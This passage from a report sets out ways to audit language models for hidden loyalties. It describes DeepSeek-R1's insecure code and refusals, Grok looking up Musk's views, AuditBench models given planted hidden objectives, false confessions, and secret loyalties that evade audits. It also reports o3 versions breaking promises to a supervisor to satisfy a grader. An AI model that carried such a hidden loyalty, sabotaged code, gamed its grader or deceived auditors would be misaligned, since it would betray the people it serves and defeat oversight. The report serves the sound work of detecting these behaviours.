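| Longer reasoning | Gap often shrinks | Gap may shrink | Gap may remain or grow |
| Group direction removed | Gap shrinks | Gap shrinks | Gap remains if other details reveal the leaders' interests |

Changing the task is the best way to tell an association from a preference. A model that associates Party B with dishonesty is likely to rate the party's members lower as treasurers, but not as football coaches. If the model instead prefers Party A's members, it is likely to favour them for both jobs and to choose them less often for eviction.

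Replacing Party A with a similar party mainly tests whether the gap is specific to Party A. The replacement, Party C, needs similar policies, voters and reputation. If the model favors Party C's members over Party B's just as much, it is probably reacting to something Parties A and C share, or to Party B's bad reputation. If Parties A and C compete for the same voters, a model that served Party A's leaders might treat Party C's members even worse than Party B's.

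The most direct test for a loyalty is to keep the party label fixed and vary what the leaders stand to gain. The council's auditor could compare a grant for a voter-registration drive before a close election with a grant to mend a clubhouse roof. Each application needs a Party A and a Party B version, because the model may rate roof repairs as more urgent whichever party applies. A model loyal to one party should favor it by a wider margin on the voter drive than on the roof.

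Whether a bias shrinks with longer reasoning is weaker evidence of whether it is a hidden loyalty or a surface bias. Mazeika reported that exchange rates between lives moved closer to 1 when models reasoned first, but racial gaps in hiring have persisted with reasoning. When Betley and colleagues asked models for estimates that would decide whether money went to a good cause, most models' longer answers were less biased. But models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate would have sent the money to a bad cause, which could produce the same pattern. An auditor should therefore set the amount of reasoning in advance instead of sorting answers by length. Claude models were less biased at higher reasoning settings, so even a bias that comes from a preference can shrink with more reasoning.

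Removing the group direction from the model's activations doesn't distinguish an association from a preference, because both depend on recognising the group. The result is more informative if the gap remains, since the model may be responding to other details in the application, such as the date of the election, although the edit may also have missed some trace of the party.

Comparing models from different developers can also help. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) tested how often models picked each country as the less cooperative one in tasks based on eight functions of the UN Security Council. Every model picked China more often than the unbiased baseline in six of the eight. A bias that all the models share is more likely to come from similar training text than from each developer planting the same loyalty. Results for France varied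 between models, so answers about France would be a better place to look for a bias specific to one developer.

### Models and their own developers

The most relevant evidence from ordinary models concerns how they treat the companies that made them. Betley and colleagues had a simulated user mention a possible investment in an AI company and ask how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, which made the investment look safer. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

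Claude models also favoured Anthropic when a user wanted research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid one. The models described the research as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic than when the user already worked there. A bias that appears in several tasks looks more like a preference or a loyalty than a narrow association, but Claude might just associate Anthropic's name with good things. The researchers warn that inferring a model's values from its behaviour can lead to mistakes.

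Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested this in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* by varying the identity they gave GPT-4o. The model doesn't reliably identify itself when accessed through its API, so the researchers could tell it that it was ChatGPT or a rival. They then gave it lists of good and bad words and had it write a company's name after each word. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98% of its answers when told it was ChatGPT, but in only 10% when told it was a competing model.

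The change of identity also affected judgements about people. GPT-4o rated two candidates for a marketing job, one who had praised GPT and one who had praised Gemini. It rated the GPT enthusiast 0.18 points higher on a seven-point scale when it answered as ChatGPT, and the Gemini enthusiast 0.07 points higher when it answered as Gemini. These gaps are small, but a fixed association with the name "GPT" would have favoured the same candidate both times.

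The result was different for the names of chief executives. Gemini 2.0 Flash strongly favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic whichever identity it was given, which looks like an ordinary association with a famous name. One experiment can therefore contain both kinds of bias.

GPT-4o's favouritism toward OpenAI doesn't look like a fixed loyalty, since one line of instructions redirected it to a competitor. A loyalty to a particular state should persist even when the model is told that someone else built it. An auditor could tell a Chinese model that an American company built it, then check whether it still treats opponents of the Chinese government worse.

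### What would settle the DeepSeek-R1 case

In the CrowdStrike tests described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 often refused to write code for Falun Gong and may have written less secure code for other groups that Beijing opposes. Cyber Daily's *DeepSeek more likely to write vulnerabilities into code requests* (2025) quotes Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike executive, warning customers that "you are unknowingly using a Loyal Language Model". In its own report, CrowdStrike is more cautious and favours an unintended negative association as the explanation.

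There is good evidence that DeepSeek's models treat Chinese politics as a special case. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed significantly from those of other, mostly Western, models on a set of 100 questions about topics sensitive in China, but not on a set of 100 about sensitive topics in American politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of requests involving harmless claims, but only 18% of those involving factual claims critical of China.

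Avoiding these topics is useful to Beijing, but it doesn't show that the model tends to advance Beijing's interests in other tasks. Results can also depend on who runs the model. Amazon's hosted version of DeepSeek-R1 did not differ from the other models on the Chinese topics, but CrowdStrike found refusals when it ran the published model itself.

The details of the refusals suggest trained avoidance. In its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes called Falun Gong "a sensitive group" and considered whether helping might be against policies. It then drafted a detailed plan for the code before refusing in one line. A model secretly working for Beijing could do more damage by delivering code with a hidden flaw than by refusing.

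The flawed code doesn't look like careful sabotage either. In CrowdStrike's example of a payment program for a bank in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1 wrote passwords or keys directly into the code. The program also wasn't valid PHP, the language it was meant to be in, so it wouldn't run and a spy couldn't exploit it. The high rate of flaws in code for the Islamic State also fits a general negative association. None of this rules out a loyalty, because a loyal model could also be bad at sabotage.

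A better test would use tasks in which an association and a loyalty predict different results.

| Task | Negative association with "Falun Gong" predicts | Loyalty to Beijing predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Website for Falun Gong | Worse code | Worse code |
| Chinese government website criticising Falun Gong | Worse code | Normal code |
| Bidding software for a firm competing with a Chinese state company | Normal code | Worse code |
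| The same software for a firm competing with a Brazilian state company | Normal code | Normal code |

The two websites should need the same features, such as a login page and a database, so that neither is harder to build. If DeepSeek-R1 wrote poor code for both, the words in the prompts would be the likely cause. If it wrote poor code for Falun Gong and for the Chinese company's competitor, but good code for the government and for the Brazilian company's competitor, loyalty would be the better explanation. Blind graders should also record whether an outsider could exploit each flaw.

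Detecting a rise in flawed code from 19% to 27% would take about 430 answers per task, if the answers are independent. CrowdStrike's unpublished results might contain a first clue, because its list of clients includes a company "tracking Chinese hackers" and one "tracking malicious hackers".

Comparing how a model treats Chinese and foreign applicants would be a poor test for hidden loyalty to the Chinese Communist Party. Many of the people the Party treats as opponents, including Uyghurs and Tibetans, are Chinese citizens, so a model that served the Party might treat some Chinese applicants worse than foreigners.

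### Grok and the evidence in an action log

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, provides a contrast because its log recorded whose views it looked up. *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (The Star, July 2025) reported that Grok 4 sometimes searched online for Musk's stance before giving an opinion. In *Grok*, the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. The log recorded a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and Grok answered "Israel".

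Nobody could tell from that answer alone whether Musk's views had played a part, but the log made it clear without a matched pair or a significance test. The log doesn't show why Grok ran the search, though. Willison found nothing about Musk in the instructions that Grok repeated to him, and guessed that Grok had reasoned from knowing that Musk owned its maker.

Grok's response to a reworded question supports this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran different searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments. Musk's interest in how people viewed the conflict didn't depend on the wording, so a disposition to serve him should have affected both answers. Grok seems to have been searching for an opinion to present as its own. In another user's run, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". These are only a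 few runs, but xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July and added an instruction to answer from independent analysis.

That instruction did not end Grok's favourable treatment of its owner. In November, Uren mentioned that Grok had insisted Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Such flattery could come from an association, a preference or a loyalty, and there was no equally revealing search to help show which.

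Auditors of other agents can look for the same kind of evidence. If the log showed that the council's model opened Party A's website before assessing grants unrelated to the party, that would justify a closer look even if approval rates were equal. A log with no such visits is less informative, because a model can learn a principal's views in training and not need to look them up.

### Why average gaps miss conditional loyalties

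A loyal model might behave normally in nearly every case and favour its principal only when something important is at stake. Suppose the council's model raises Party A's approval rate by 20 percentage points for grants that could affect a close election, and treats the parties equally otherwise. If 2% of applications are of that kind, the average gap is

0.02 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points.

By the sample-size rule used earlier, if the decision changes in 5% of pairs, detecting this average gap takes

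7.84 × 0.05 / 0.004² = 24,500 pairs.

Now suppose the auditor tests only the grants that could affect the election. A 20-point gap means that at least 20% of decisions change. If 25% do, the auditor needs

7.84 × 0.25 / 0.20² = 49 pairs.

Testing under the right condition therefore makes the audit 500 times smaller. An audit of all grants with a few thousand pairs would probably find no significant gap, and could even pass an equivalence test with a one-point margin. That result would be correct about the average, but the bias could still help decide an election.

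The auditor usually doesn't know the condition in advance, but could list 50 candidates, such as upcoming elections, leaked documents and criticism of a leader, and test each one separately. A Bonferroni correction for 50 tests raises the 7.84 in the rule to about 17, so each condition needs about 107 pairs. The total is about 5,350 pairs, less than a quarter of what the untargeted audit needs, but the search finds nothing if the real condition isn't on the list.

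The auditor should report each condition separately, because opposite effects could cancel out in the average. For example, a model might approve Party A's applications more often before an election and penalize a rebellious branch of the party afterwards.

### Audits of models with known hidden behaviours

Researchers test auditing methods by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and checking whether auditors find it. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams looked for a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training was scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

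*AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. With that tool, a helper model wrote the beginnings of many different texts, and the audited model continued them outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best prompting tools.

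One of the behaviours was favouritism, where a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through ordinary questions. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different AI companies. With this tool, the agent identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor of the council's model could use the tool in the same way to find conditions worth testing with matched pairs.

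A model's confessions are unreliable evidence. Altering models' activations to make them more honest reduced the agent's success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models then produced false confessions. A confession of loyalty to Party A could also be false, so the auditor still has to test the model's decisions.

These success rates may be too optimistic for real audits. The agent had ten guesses and knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, so the results don't show how often it would report one in a model that has none. The average success rate also ranged from 22.2% to 51.3% depending on how the researchers trained the models. Sheshadri and colleagues add that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that develops gradually during ordinary training.

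In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that questioning alone seldom exposed a secret loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom it served. An auditor should therefore start by listing those the model might plausibly serve. For the council's model, the list might include the developer, its owner, its home government, both parties and any company that adapted the model for the council.

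### Comparing two models' internals

An auditor with access to the weights can also look for political features that one model has and another lacks. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, did this with a *crosscoder*, which resembles the feature dictionaries described earlier but covers two models at once. Their version divides the features into three sets:

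activations of model 1 ≈ shared features + features for model 1 only

activations of model 2 ≈ shared features + features for model 2 only

A computer adjusts all three sets until they rebuild both models' activations as accurately as possible on the same texts. Patterns that both models represent similarly can go into the shared set, which leaves the other two sets for the differences.

The researchers compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. One of the features they found only in Qwen was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened this feature and gave a more truthful answer when they pushed the feature the other way. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a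 claim of American superiority.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether these features were specific to one country by strengthening each one while the model answered questions about other countries. The model still began to write about the Chinese Communist Party or American greatness, which suggests that the features don't represent propaganda or patriotism in general.

A comparison of a small DeepSeek model with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B found a similar Communist Party feature in the DeepSeek model. That model is built on Qwen3-8B and may have inherited the feature from it, so the result is not independent evidence about DeepSeek's own training.

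Most features that appeared in only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The search can also miss features that do, as the researchers found the Communist Party feature in all five of their runs on Qwen and Llama but the American one in only four. They do not say whether the features came from deliberate training or from the data.

A feature can make a model repeat a party's views without disposing it to serve that party. To test whether the feature does both, an auditor could suppress it while the model does the four coding tasks in the DeepSeek table. If suppressing it improved the code for the Chinese company's competitor and left the other firm's code unchanged, the feature would be part of something much closer to a loyalty. If suppressing it changed only the model's answers about Tiananmen Square, the feature would look more like one for political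 speech.

### Inspecting the training data

Developers can search the training data for the source of a gap. For the council's model, a reviewer would collect every example that mentions Party A, Party B or a similar party, hide the names, and compare how favourable the examples are. Many news reports about Party B's scandals would support the association explanation. Sample conversations in which an assistant quietly steers people towards Party A would be hard to explain except as an attempt to plant a loyalty.

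Training sets are too large for people to read in full, so reviewers need an automated filter to narrow them down. Suppose that 1,000 of a million examples were planted, and that the filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 900 planted examples and 9,990 others, so only about one flagged example in 12 would be planted. A developer that suspects a particular principal could still manage to read all the flagged examples.

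Outsiders can seldom inspect all the training data, because even companies that publish a model's weights rarely publish all the data behind it. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law requires AI providers to explain their training data to the authorities, but that doesn't help a foreign bank audit a model. Even if the data shows no obvious attempt to make a model treat groups differently, the model may still do so. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, DeepSeek-R1's insecure code is a side effect of political training that had nothing to do with programming.

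### Teaching a model that two parties want opposite things

The most direct way to learn which of two parties a model favours is to test it when their preferences conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) introduces a method for this in a study of a different kind of allegiance. It examines whether models do what the automated grader that scores their answers during training rewards, or what their developers intend. A model's ordinary behaviour can't show which when the two are the same.

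In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set stated that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model became much more sensitive to what the grader rewarded as training went on.

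Stating the two parties' wishes in the prompt would be simpler than training the model on documents, but the model may not believe the prompt or may recognise a test. In one of the researchers' examples, a model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and chose the developers' side. Training on documents is meant to instil the belief without putting any sign of a test in the prompt.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that the method could measure other dispositions, and it seems well suited to political loyalty. The developer could teach one copy of the council's model that Party A's leaders want official reports in bullet points and Party B's leaders want paragraphs, and teach another copy the opposite. Both would then write reports on subjects such as road repairs, without any mention of either party.

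If the first copy used bullet points in 70% of its reports and the second in 40%, the model's choice of format would have moved 30 percentage points towards what Party A's leaders wanted. An association between Party B and misused funds wouldn't explain this shift, because bullet points have nothing to do with honesty. A preference for Party A's ordinary members wouldn't explain it either, because the format of a road report doesn't benefit them.

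Testing a single copy would leave the result ambiguous. A model that used bullet points 70% of the time might already favor them, or might use them more because the documents it read discussed them so much. In the promise test, both sets of documents made the earlier version of o3 break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because both discussed honesty. Comparing two copies cancels out a shift that affects them equally.

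The developer should repeat the comparison with other pairs of parties, because the model may follow whichever party is in government or better known. The method also requires training the model, so the council couldn't use it on a rented commercial one.

This test could still miss a conditional loyalty. If the model served Party A's leaders only when an election was close, its road reports might show no effect. The developer should therefore also test reports on subjects that could influence the vote.
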